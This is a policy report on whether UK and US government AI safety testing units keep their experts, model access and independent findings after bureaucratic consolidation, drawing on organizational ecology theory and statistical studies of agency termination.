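# How Government AI Safety Testing Capacity Survives Bureaucratic Consolidation

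## Government AI testing units and what consolidation means

A government AI testing unit is a small team of public employees that evaluates advanced AI models. It tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or explaining how to make a biological weapon. It also looks for flaws in the refusals and filters that should keep a model from helping with such things. The two best-known units, one British and one American, date from 2023 and have since changed their names. In 2026, both came under new direction from the center of their governments. Neither government closed its unit, but it is harder to observe whether the experts stay and remain free to report what they find.

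The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the larger of the two. In mid-2026 it listed funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to national supercomputing. In July 2026 the government moved AISI from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which it was breaking up, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

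Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The center opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI, in autumn 2026. This report calls it CAISI throughout. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

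### From access to report

A unit needs access to a model before it can test it. Anyone can download and run an open model, because its developer publishes the trained weights, but outsiders can reach a closed model only through an interface the developer controls. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the London defense think tank RUSI, relies on this distinction throughout. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that recent open models have about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A unit that loses the companies' cooperation can therefore still test models, but only ones that trail the best by some months.

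The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which its staff wrote near the end of their first year, gives the fullest account of what testers need from a company. They want the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. They also want to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their choosing. They need this access because refusals hide capabilities that an attacker could use after getting round the refusals. Finally, they want regular talks with the engineers who know the model best. CAISI already has much of this. Developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Slides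 from NIST (2026) also describe a waiver of the companies' terms of service, which lets testers attack a model's defenses without breaching the contract.

The next tests concern real harm. AISI's staff start from a risk model, an account of how a particular kind of attacker could use AI to do damage. Writing one often requires highly sensitive information about threats and who is behind them. The tests that take the fewest resources are automated question sets, where another AI model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. AISI warns against drawing strong claims from these alone. In agent tasks, the model uses tools over many steps, for instance to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model at length. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.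 The results of all these tests mean little unless the unit has baselines, the scores of people or other models on the same tasks.

Testing has to fit between the day the model arrives and the day the company wants to release it. AISI piloted three tiers of testing to fit this window. Light automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, a standard tier adds one to two weeks of manual work, and an elevated tier, with full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, can take several weeks more. Staff write and review the experiment plan and a draft report before the model arrives.

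This work runs on infrastructure that outsiders rarely see. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes five layers of it, which the institute spent two years building. They range from the testing framework and sealed environments for untrusted code to supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest open models.

Results go to the developer before release, so that it can fix its safeguards, and to the parts of government that deal with the threat. The public gets less information. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, writing as AISI's director and chief technology officer, said that its tests are not safety certificates and that it cannot publish every result because the results often contain sensitive material. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a unit is withholding results for security reasons or because its superiors told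 it to.

A unit's capacity is the people, money, computing power, model access and methods that these steps require. Its independence is its power to choose its tests, reach its own findings and report them without the host or the tested company altering them. The host is the larger organization that contains the unit. It controls the unit's money, hiring and clearances, so it affects both capacity and independence.

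### Why the units began as exceptions

Existing government departments had almost nobody who could do this work. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the British taskforce that became AISI, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Computer Weekly reported later that year that Hogarth's team admitted it could not compete with companies on pay and recruited by appealing to the mission.

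The taskforce offered speed and standing within government. Its head, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced an initial £100 million and "delegated authority" on the model of the Vaccine Taskforce, the team that secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. But the taskforce was still part of the department, whose top official answered for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied. Much of what made it unusual was the prime minister's personal backing, which could be lost when the prime minister changed.

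In Washington the exception was more a matter of personnel law. A special hiring authority lets a unit hire faster, pay more or appoint for fixed terms outside normal civil service rules. A NIST job notice for a technical post at CAISI uses one called direct-hire authority, under which officials do not rate and rank applicants. NIST can extend the appointment up to four years without a new competition, and pay follows NIST's own performance-based system. Job security can be weak, as a recruit may face a one-year trial, after which employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". CAISI also borrows people through the guest-researcher arrangements and non-profit collaborations described in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argued that keeping hundreds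 of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and probably exceed what existing authorities allow, so it recommended ways to call in outside experts during a crisis.

Access to models also depended on the developers' consent. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised it to the British taskforce in 2023. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. AISI's leaders saw early that the companies' goodwill might not be enough. On the institute's first anniversary, Ilott and Leung said the plan to put it on a statutory footing was a critical step toward the "power and independence" it needed.

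Few of these exceptions belong to the unit. The hiring authority and pay system belong to NIST, companies sign their agreements with a particular agency, and direct access to the prime minister lasts only as long as the prime minister wants it. When the unit's host changes, someone has to transfer or rebuild each exception, and one can be lost by accident.

### Five forms of consolidation

Consolidation is any change that puts a unit under a larger or different organization. In a transfer, the whole unit moves to a new host. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office is a clear example. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* listed it in July 2026, alongside AI strategy and public sector AI adoption, which were also going to the Cabinet Office. A transfer can leave the team and its work intact, but it changes who approves the unit's budget, hiring and clearances.

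A merger joins a unit with others that do similar work. It is meant to create a larger pool of specialists, but it requires choosing one leader and one set of tools. In the same announcement, Britain created a OneGov Delivery Agency to run services such as recruitment, pensions and security vetting together. A merger of testing units would also pool similar work, but with staff who are harder to find.

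Absorption goes further because the unit becomes one team inside a larger office and may lose its own budget and its head's access to ministers. An earlier reorganization put i.AI, the British government's incubator for AI, inside the Government Digital Service. The Digital Service then moved to the culture department in July 2026 (Dunlop, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*), which moved i.AI a second time.

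Officials can start reporting to a different office without any change to the organization chart, so an outsider who checks only the chart could miss it. ABC News reported that in autumn 2026 the White House asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, while the center remained in the Commerce Department. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information, three senior officials would answer to the president's science and technology policy director and the national cyber director.

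A unit that is renamed and given a new mission may stay where it is, but its host gains more control over its purpose. Under its newest name, CAISI still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also assigns it to guard against foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A team that takes on new duties with the same budget has less time for the old ones, even if nobody cancels a test.

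### Four tests of survival

A government can truthfully announce that a unit has survived any of these changes when most of its value has gone. It helps to keep four tests apart:

- Existence: the unit still has a name, a head and a budget.
- People: its experts have stayed, or equally good ones have replaced them.
- Technical work: it can still get the models and run the harder evaluations on them.
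- Independent findings: its conclusions remain its own and reach those who decide, in time to matter.

A hypothetical unit of 30 people, 20 of them scientists and engineers, moves from a science ministry to a large security department and keeps its name and budget. The new department caps pay and takes nine months to fill a post. Within a year, 12 of the 20 have left, and the department has replaced them with policy generalists already on its payroll, so the headcount is 30 again. Two companies have let their agreements with the unit lapse because the department's lawyers want different terms. The remaining engineers run old question sets on models they can download. A deputy in the department's front office softens the summaries, and the minister reads them after the models have gone on sale. None of these problems show in the department's annual report, which accurately lists 30 staff and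 a record number of evaluations.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, but neither count shows whether an evaluation was a light run of a few days or weeks of expert work. In early November 2026, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but on November 24 the center released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI). The draft is evidence that people there are still working on methods, but it reveals little about whether they can publish an unwelcome finding on a particular company's model.

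Conversely, if an absorbed team keeps its people, tools and access, and its results reach the right officials, losing its name may matter very little.

### The case for consolidation

A unit with a few dozen specialists is fragile, because two or three resignations can end a line of work. A larger host organization can lend it staff and spread the cost of lawyers, computing and secure buildings.

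Access to secrets is a stronger reason for choosing a particular host in AI testing than in most fields. To judge whether a model would really help a weapons maker, testers need to know what weapons makers find difficult, and governments classify much of that knowledge. AISI's staff named this as what state evaluators can add to the work of private ones. Access is easier when the host grants clearances and has its own secure rooms. CAISI's stated mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, and although its company agreements support testing in classified environments, it relies on partners for much of the expertise. It chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, whose members include the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. TRAINS lets a unit draw on secret knowledge without moving, so the need for access does not by itself determine who the host should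 be.

Consolidation may also affect a testing unit's influence. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up an AI taskforce in July 2026, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* cited the Vaccine Taskforce as evidence that an empowered unit clearly accountable to the prime minister gets exceptional results. A White House official gave a similar reason for bringing CAISI's leaders closer, pointing to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers in an ABC News story hoped the change would bring the center more prominence and perhaps an increase in its small budget of $10 million a year. Critics in the story feared that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry.

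Consolidation can also cut duplication. Starmer (2026), then prime minister, told Parliament in April that moving a national security fund into the Cabinet Office would simplify its leadership and delivery. RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* suggested that people working on online threats might welcome the end of the science department, because it had been one of seven departments with responsibilities in their field. Consolidation appeals to AI companies because they would deal with a single office instead of several agencies asking for the same unreleased model.

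But a restructuring could cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, salary alignment and lost productivity, according to Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Dunlop also noted that the Government Digital Service had struggled to transform public services from inside the Cabinet Office, so a place at the center does not guarantee influence. Access to classified knowledge looks like the most durable argument for consolidation, since influence depends on who holds the senior posts nearby.

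### When politics causes both the move and the departures

If half of a unit's experts leave in the year after a transfer, the transfer may not be the cause. A new leader's priorities can lead to a reorganization and, separately, drive out people who joined to serve the old priorities. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor causes two events and makes one look like the cause of the other. Departures can also lead to a transfer, because a unit that has already lost its leader and its best staff is easier to take over.

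Two months after AISI's transfer, Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step back from the full-time post of chief technology officer "due to personal circumstances". The timing suggests that the transfer may have contributed. But Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, a job that any change of prime minister puts in question, and the stated reason may be true.

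The director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was dismissed after only days in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. By August, Congress was asking why the center's reports had stopped. News of the White House reporting line came in October, after all of these events. But according to the account Reuters relayed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two White House officials to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would mean the new arrangement began in April, the same month as the dismissal.

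The best way to separate the effects of a move from those of politics is to compare units. If units that weren't moved lost just as many people under the same government, politics is the more likely cause. If a unit moved without a change of government and its experts still left, the move is the more likely cause. There are only two large AI testing units and three years of history, so most of these comparisons have to come from other kinds of agency.

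## What organizational ecology predicts

Sociologists who work in organizational ecology study whole populations of similar organizations, such as every newspaper in a country, and estimate the rates at which they open, change and close. The field's best-known claims give a reason to worry that the move itself could harm a young unit, even when the new host is better than the old one.

### Why young organizations fail more often

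The idea that new organizations fail at higher rates than old ones, known as the liability of newness, goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 handbook chapter, *Social Structure and Organizations*. Singh and Lumsden set out the reasons in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990). People in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles, and they spend a lot of time coordinating those roles and getting used to one another. They also have to win clients from established competitors the clients already know.

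Stinchcombe was writing about new forms of organization as well as new organizations, as Talking About Organizations discusses in *Social Structure & Organizations*, its podcast episode on the chapter. The founders of a country's fiftieth newspaper can hire people who have worked on the other 49. The first AI testing units were new organizations of a new kind, so their founders had nobody to copy. Later researchers mostly compared young and old organizations of a single kind. Yang and Aldrich (2017) argue in *"The liability of newness" revisited* that what those researchers tested doesn't match what Stinchcombe proposed.

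In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed that, because organizations are hard to change, much of the change among them happens through selection. Organizations that no longer fit their conditions close, and new ones with a different design replace them. This challenged the view of most scholars, who assumed that managers adapt their organizations to new conditions. If Hannan and Freeman are right, a government that wants a new kind of expertise will do better to found a unit than to convert an old department, which is roughly what Britain and the United States did in 2023.

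### Structural inertia and the organizational core

Seven years later, Hannan and Freeman explained in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* why organizations are hard to change. Clients, funders and courts prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. To do both, an organization has to reproduce its structure from day to day, keeping the same roles and procedures whoever is at work. It gets better at this with age, as its routines settle and outsiders come to trust them. But the better it reproduces its structure, the harder that structure is to change. Older organizations therefore fail less often and change less easily.

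Inertia in this sense is relative to how fast the surroundings change. A tax office that takes two years to reorganize may be quick enough, because tax law changes slowly, but a testing unit that took that long would miss several generations of models.

Demand for accountability is strongest where a product or service carries significant risk. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of medicine, where society wants a licensed doctor to treat the sick by accepted procedures and may care less about whether every patient fully recovers. Testing units face a similar demand. A company that hears its model could help someone build a weapon will ask whether the testers used an accepted method, and much of this field has no settled method yet.

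Hannan and Freeman separated an organization's core from its periphery and ranked the core's four features from hardest to easiest to change: mission, form of authority, technology (including employees' skills) and marketing strategy, meaning how the organization deals with the outsiders it serves. Universities change textbooks all the time, but turning a liberal arts college into a vocational school would, in their words, "raise fundamental questions about the nature of the organization".

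By this list, a new reporting line is a core change for a testing unit because it changes who has authority, while a new name or building is peripheral. The informal reporting line from CAISI's leaders to the White House would therefore count as a core change, as would AISI's transfer to the Cabinet Office. The theory would predict much more disruption if the Cabinet Office also changed AISI's mission or how its engineers work.

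Researchers have not applied the distinction consistently. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (2003), point out that one study treated a new chief executive as a peripheral change while another treated a new editor-in-chief as a core one. This inconsistency lets a defender of the theory classify any harmless change as peripheral after the fact. Dobrev and colleagues prefer to judge a change by the unplanned changes that follow from it. By that standard, a transfer that forces a unit to redo its clearances, pay grades, computing contracts and company agreements is a core change, regardless of how officials describe it.

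### The reset hypothesis

Changing the core disrupts the routines and outside relationships that made an older organization less likely to fail. Its people have to learn new roles, and outsiders have to decide again whether to trust it. According to Hannan and Freeman's reset hypothesis, such a change brings back the liability of newness, raising the organization's risk of failure toward that of a new one.

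One common way to write the liability of newness is as a failure rate that falls with age toward a floor:

r(t) = a + b·exp(−ct)

Here r(t) is the rate of failure per year at age t. The constant a is the risk that never goes away, b is the extra risk at founding, and c sets how quickly the extra risk fades. To get the chance of surviving from age s to age s + 3, add up the rate over those three years and take the exponential of minus the total:

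H = 3a + (b/c)·[exp(−cs) − exp(−c(s + 3))], and the chance of survival = exp(−H)

As an illustration, suppose a testing unit has a = 0.03, b = 0.20 and c = 0.5 per year. Nobody has estimated these numbers for real testing units. The unit starts with a failure rate of 0.23 per year, which drops to about 0.075 by its third birthday. If its government leaves it alone at that point, H is 0.159 and it has about an 85% chance of surviving three more years. If a transfer resets its clock to zero, H rises to 0.401 and the chance falls to about 67%. The same formula covers some other cases:

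| Illustrative unit | Chance of surviving the next three years |
|---|---|
| Age three, no transfer | 85% |
| Age three, transfer sets the clock back to age one | 76% |
| Age three, transfer resets the clock to zero | 67% |
| Age three, full reset now and another a year later | 61% |
| Age ten, no transfer | 91% |
| Age ten, transfer resets the clock to zero | 67% |

The last two rows are a little surprising. An older unit has more to lose from a full reset because it has built up more of the protection that the reset removes. The hypothesis therefore applies to older units as well as young ones, though a young unit has less protection to begin with.

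### Tests of the reset

The classic test is Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett's *Resetting the Clock* (1993), which covers 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. It models how the hazard of failure, the rate at which surviving newspapers closed, moved after a change such as publishing more or less often. The hazard rose immediately and the effect then declined with time, which is the pattern a reset should produce. One change also made another of the same type more likely, and this effect faded too. The size of the effects varied with the type of change and when it came in a newspaper's life.

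The second finding may matter to governments as much as the first. If one reorganization makes another more likely, a unit may not get the stable years it needs to recover. In the illustration above, a second reset within a year subtracts another six percentage points.

If organizations fail more often after a change, the cause could be the disruption of changing or a new structure that is worse than the old one. Barnett and Carroll separated these two effects in a 1995 review. The process effect is the harm done by changing at all, and it lasts as long as the reorganization does. The content effect is the lasting difference between the new structure and the old, and it can be good or bad. Most studies that separate the two find a harmful process effect for core changes. Dobrev and colleagues found one among American carmakers that shifted their position in the range of available technology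 between 1885 and 1981.

Separating the process effect from the content effect suggests a fairer way to judge a proposed transfer, because a better host could eventually make up for a disruptive move. In the illustration, suppose the new host cuts the permanent risk a from 0.03 to 0.01. The transferred unit would still need about 15 years to catch up with an identical unit that stayed. If the new host removed the permanent risk, catching up would still take about ten years. These figures depend on invented numbers and a full reset, but they show how large the content effect has to be to offset the process effect that comes first.

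The test most relevant to technical staff comes from Silicon Valley. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, asked founders and current chief executives of young technology companies how they thought about employment: why people would stay, how to choose them and how to direct their work. They then tracked 154 companies until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Companies whose chief executive had a different model of employment from the founder's failed at about three times the rate of the others. Hiring a chief executive from outside had no appreciable effect by itself.

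One of the most common switches in the sample resembles what can happen when a department absorbs a technical team. Of 49 companies founded on an "engineering" model, in which people come for interesting work and colleagues hold one another accountable, 12 had moved to a bureaucratic model that relied on formal procedures. The study doesn't show that this switch was worse than others. But the labor market was extremely tight, as it is in AI testing, so employees who disliked the new arrangement could easily leave.

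The same study is weak evidence for a reset. Letting the failure rate vary with age did not significantly improve its models, so the sample showed no liability of newness that a change could restart. The tripled failure rate looks more like the effect of disruption. The study may have missed a liability of newness because it only included companies that had already grown to ten employees, which leaves out the months when failure is most likely, and because it had only 28 failures to analyze.

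### Results that cut the other way

Hannan and colleagues list 13 earlier tests of the claim that changing core features is hazardous, in populations ranging from hospitals and wineries to radio stations and social movements. Most of the researchers took their results as support, but some did not. One exception is Kraatz and Zajac (1996), which studied liberal arts colleges that added vocational programs, a change close to the one Hannan and Freeman had used as their example of a threat to the core. The colleges did not suffer and often did better. Students wanted vocational courses, so the content effect probably outweighed any harm from the process of changing.

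Other studies found that the failure rate rises before it falls. Brüderl and Schüssler found that new West German businesses were protected just after founding. Their failure rate rose once they had used up their starting capital and fell only later, a pattern called the liability of adolescence. Singh and Lumsden cite similar work by Levinthal and Fichman on how initial endowments delay failure. A testing unit's endowment is its first budget, the goodwill of the companies and the personal interest of a prime minister or cabinet secretary. If a transfer brings a new endowment, it could make the unit safer for a year or two and postpone the danger to the next budget round. Survival through the first year after a transfer would then be weak evidence that the unit will last.

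Average failure rates can also fall with age without any liability of newness, because fragile units tend to fail first. Suppose half of all new units are fragile, with a failure rate of 0.30 per year, and half are robust, with a rate of 0.03. The average rate at founding is 0.165. After six years most of the fragile units have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.075, although no single unit has become safer. Singh and Lumsden call this population heterogeneity. It matters here because a robust unit is still robust after a transfer. Sorting is probably not the whole explanation, since Hannan found that failure rates fell with age even after allowing for unobserved differences between organizations. But the more of the decline it explains, the less a transfer can raise a unit's failure rate by resetting its age.

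### Reputation and allies

Singh and Lumsden suggest that age could also be a proxy for skills that help an organization survive, or for support from outside institutions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed an account of outside support for government agencies in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American federal agencies between 1862 and 1928.

Carpenter asked why some agencies could follow their own policies when politicians wanted something else. He called an agency autonomous if it acted on its own judgment, even beyond the freedom a statute gave it, and politicians let it because stopping it would do them too much political damage. The agencies he studied became autonomous in stages. They developed preferences of their own, and officials in the middle ranks, often bureau chiefs who stayed for many years, built the ability to carry them out. The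 agencies then earned a reputation for doing something valuable that nobody else could do. Finally, they established that reputation across a varied network of supporters, such as farmers, professional societies, women's groups and newspapers, that no single party or politician controlled.

The Forest Service is the example closest to consolidation. Under Gifford Pinchot, the Agriculture Department's small forestry bureau built a reputation for scientific expertise and a wide circle of allies. In 1905 Congress transferred the national forest reserves to Pinchot's bureau from the Interior Department, which had a much weaker reputation. The reorganization strengthened the bureau because it already had the better reputation. After President Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910, the Forest Service stayed in the Agriculture Department and kept the forests.

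Hannan and Freeman's work suggests that a unit should avoid changes to its core until it has settled, while Carpenter's theory suggests that it should spend its early years acquiring supporters who would object if someone weakened it. The two are compatible if much of what an organization gains with age is reputation. A unit that moves to a new host can keep its reputation, but not a hiring authority that belongs to the old host.

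AI testing units would find Carpenter's advice hard to follow. Farmers could see whether the Agriculture Department's help worked, but much of a testing unit's best work is secret. The outsiders who know its quality best are the companies whose models it tests. Their support would protect the unit from being abolished, but relying on it could make the unit somewhat less independent. A broader set of allies would include scientists, security officials, foreign counterparts and legislators from more than one party.

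### Applying the theory to government

Newspapers close when they run out of money, but public agencies close or shrink when politicians decide they should. A politician may keep a weak agency for its symbolic value or abolish a good one because a predecessor created it. Competition from established rivals with loyal clients, an important part of Stinchcombe's argument, also matters less for a government testing unit. His internal reasons why new organizations fail apply much better, because scientists and security officials who have never worked together have to learn how, whether their employer is public or private.

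A testing unit is also not a complete organization, though it can still meet Stinchcombe's broad definition, which requires continuous functioning and fairly specific purposes. That definition includes armies, which serve a larger political structure, but not a campaign committee assembled for one candidate. AISI and CAISI would qualify, though the British taskforce of 2023 might not have. The later evidence is narrower. Hannan and colleagues dropped nine companies from their sample because they were wholly owned subsidiaries, the nearest business equivalent of a unit inside a host.

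They also had to decide what counts as failure when one organization takes over another. They found 100 companies that had ceased to exist independently, 70 of them through acquisition. Because a sale in Silicon Valley is often a success, they scored each acquisition using press and analysts' reports, and counted only 11 as failures. Anyone who studies government units has the same problem but no analysts' reports to help resolve it. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would cover only existence, the first of the four tests of survival.

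For the other three, the theory's mechanisms are more useful than its death rates. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman observes in *The Limits of Organizational Change* that a job title, a location or a unit's reputation may matter as much as salary when a person decides whether to stay. Bureau chiefs commonly resent reorganizations that affect their position and access, even when they lose nothing directly. A transfer can therefore drive experts out even if the budget stays the same, and in a small unit those departures could be the main way a reset happens.

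On balance, the disruption argument applies to government more convincingly than the strict reset argument does. The exact curve in the reset argument comes from markets, and it doesn't always appear even there. Evidence from many kinds of organization, including some that don't depend on sales, supports the claim that changing a unit's authority, mission and employment terms all at once will interrupt its work.

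### Predictions for public agencies

Records of public agencies can help to decide between these accounts, which disagree about what should follow a move.

- If a move restarts the liability of newness, closures and lost functions will cluster in the first few years after it and then become rarer. If the liability of adolescence is the better model, the first year or so will be calm and the trouble will start when the new host's initial support runs out. If sorting explains most of the age pattern, moves will make little difference between units that were equally strong beforehand.
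- Changes to mission, authority or terms of employment should do more harm than a new name, a new building or a new head. A unit that keeps its own pay rules, tools and company agreements should recover sooner, because fewer further changes follow from the move.
- A unit that a government has reorganized once should be more likely to face another reorganization of the same kind soon afterward.
- Reorganizations should take longer and cost more than the officials who order them expect. *The Fog of Change* (2003) derives this from limited foresight: leaders cannot see all the connected parts that will also have to change, so they systematically underestimate how long the reorganization will last.
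- If Carpenter is right, age will predict little once researchers take reputation and allies into account. Units with several independent groups of supporters should keep their freedom to report unwelcome findings after a move, while units that depend on one minister should lose it when that minister leaves, even if nobody moves them at all.

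## Statistical studies of agency survival

Political scientists have tracked the creation and disappearance of public agencies since the 1970s, and their records can test some of these predictions. The first count, Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), suggested that agencies rarely disappear. It compared the agencies within American executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Only 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared, as Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen report in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010).

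*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reached almost the opposite result. Of 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onward, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. The article gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure The Wilson Quarterly used when it summarized the work in *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, which misses any that opened after the first date and closed before the second. Boin and colleagues list 63 bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 43 had closed by 1973. Kaufman's method would miss all 43.

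Kaufman also looked only at cabinet departments, where many of the older agencies did the core work of the state. He recorded a death only when the boundary around a group of people had disappeared, while Lewis used a looser definition. The period may matter too, because Congress created a larger share of the older agencies by statute. Lewis's figure is the better guide for a new unit, since Kaufman's sample mostly reflects the survival of established agencies.

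### How a hazard model works

The share of agencies that have ended is a crude measure because agencies are observed for different lengths of time. An agency created in 1995 had only two years to end before Lewis's data stopped, while one created in 1950 had 47. Researchers account for this with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. An agency still open when the data stop contributes the years it has survived, so the model does not need its closing date. Lewis's data cover 6,550 years of agency life, with about one termination for every 26 years.

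Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much a feature of an agency multiplies its yearly risk of ending, without requiring the researcher to assume how that risk changes with age. A coefficient b multiplies the risk by exp(b). In one version, Lewis's coefficient for creation by statute is −0.68, and exp(−0.68) is 0.51, so agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action. If, for example, an agency created by executive order had a 6% chance of ending each year and a statutory one had 3%, their chances of lasting ten years would be 54% and 74%.

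### When the risk peaks

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to study how an agency's risk of ending changes with age. They removed temporary agencies and some misclassified ones, leaving 398, of which 227 had ended. In their theory, a politician learns about an agency mainly from its rare public failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so the politician has a reason to wait for more evidence. The risk should therefore start low, peak as evidence comes in, and fall as the remaining agencies prove acceptable.

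In the data, the risk of termination peaked at about five years, which looks more like the liability of adolescence than the liability of newness. The evidence for the rise before the peak is weaker than the evidence for the decline after it. In the model with the fewest assumptions, the risk is about the same in years two and five, and the difference between years one and five is barely significant at a lenient threshold. Models that assume a smoother curve support the rise more strongly.

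If AI testing units follow the same pattern, those founded in 2023 would be at greatest risk around 2028. But Carpenter and Lewis measured age from an agency's creation, even if the agency later moved, so their curve can't be used to test the reset hypothesis.

### Statute, hierarchy and independence

Lewis gives two reasons to expect a statute to protect an agency. Closing an agency created by statute usually takes another law, whereas an official could close one created only by executive action. An agency created by statute also has potential defenders on two sets of congressional committees, those that authorize programs and those that fund them.

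Lewis tested other protections in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), which estimates how long agencies last instead of their yearly risk of termination. Agencies created by statute lasted about 1.6 times as long as those that were not. Agencies that bypassed the normal White House budget review lasted about four times as long, and those whose appointees had to come from both parties lasted about three times as long. These two estimates are less precise because only 39 agencies bypassed the budget review and 23 had party-balance rules. Fixed terms for agency heads are a popular proposal for protecting independence. Agencies with fixed terms lasted about 1.5 times as long, but the evidence for any effect was weak.

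Lewis argued in a 2004 article that Congress changes its views more slowly than the presidency changes hands. An agency beyond the president's reach therefore keeps producing policies that Congress can accept, so Congress leaves it alone. Lewis assumed this link because nobody had a usable measure of policy across all agencies.

Agencies with powerful allies may also be more likely to obtain a statute and to survive longer. Lewis controlled for an agency's type of work and the politics of the year it opened, but had no direct measure of support from outside groups. If Carpenter is right about the value of allies, some of the protection that appears to come from the statute may come from that support.

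The New Deal bodies offer a partial check, because they all began under the same president, with a Congress of the same party, in the same economic crisis. Boin and colleagues found no significant survival benefit for those created by law. Their sample had only 63 bodies, so the margin of error is wide and just includes the halving of risk that Lewis found. Together, the two results make a modest effect more plausible than a large one.

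New Deal bodies created outside any existing agency had a higher risk of termination than the others for about their first five and a half years, and a lower risk after that. A host agency may protect a young unit that can't yet defend itself. The finding is some evidence against the idea that a testing unit should be as independent as possible from the start.

The evidence on distance from the president is too unstable to predict what will happen to a unit that moves to the Cabinet Office or reports to the White House. By one measure of distance, being close to the president protected New Deal bodies for about four years and harmed them later. By another, the bodies furthest away were safer at first and more at risk after about 14 years.

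Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Bodies with executive functions, and departments run by a board or director instead of a minister, had a little over half the yearly risk of termination that advisory committees had. They did not estimate a separate effect for statutes.

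The purpose of a body mattered as well. Regulators had half the yearly risk of termination of bodies that represented groups such as consumers. Greasley and Hanretty attribute this to the credibility a government loses with investors when it closes a regulator. Bodies created to supply expertise had about three-quarters of the risk of the representative ones, but that estimate was not significant at the 5% level. A testing unit resembles an expert body more than a regulator, so it probably gets less of this protection.

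### A change of party or of minister

In the American data, an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at the agency's creation. The risk rose most when control of both the White House and Congress passed from one party to the other. Lewis adds the separate effects to get a combined increase of 236%, but a Cox model requires multiplying them, which gives a larger figure.

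Greasley and Hanretty expected an even stronger effect in Britain, where a new majority in Parliament faces fewer obstacles, but they found practically none. Bodies created by an ideologically distant government were no more likely to end, although right-wing governments closed more bodies overall when public debt was at ordinary levels. One possible reason is that each party spares the other's agencies so that its own will survive the next change of power. Another is that the agencies adjust to a new government enough to avoid closure.

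James and colleagues studied a different group of British bodies, the executive agencies that delivered public services between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tended to end agencies created by previous ministers, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to be ended, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies with some financial independence from the annual budget were somewhat less likely to be ended.

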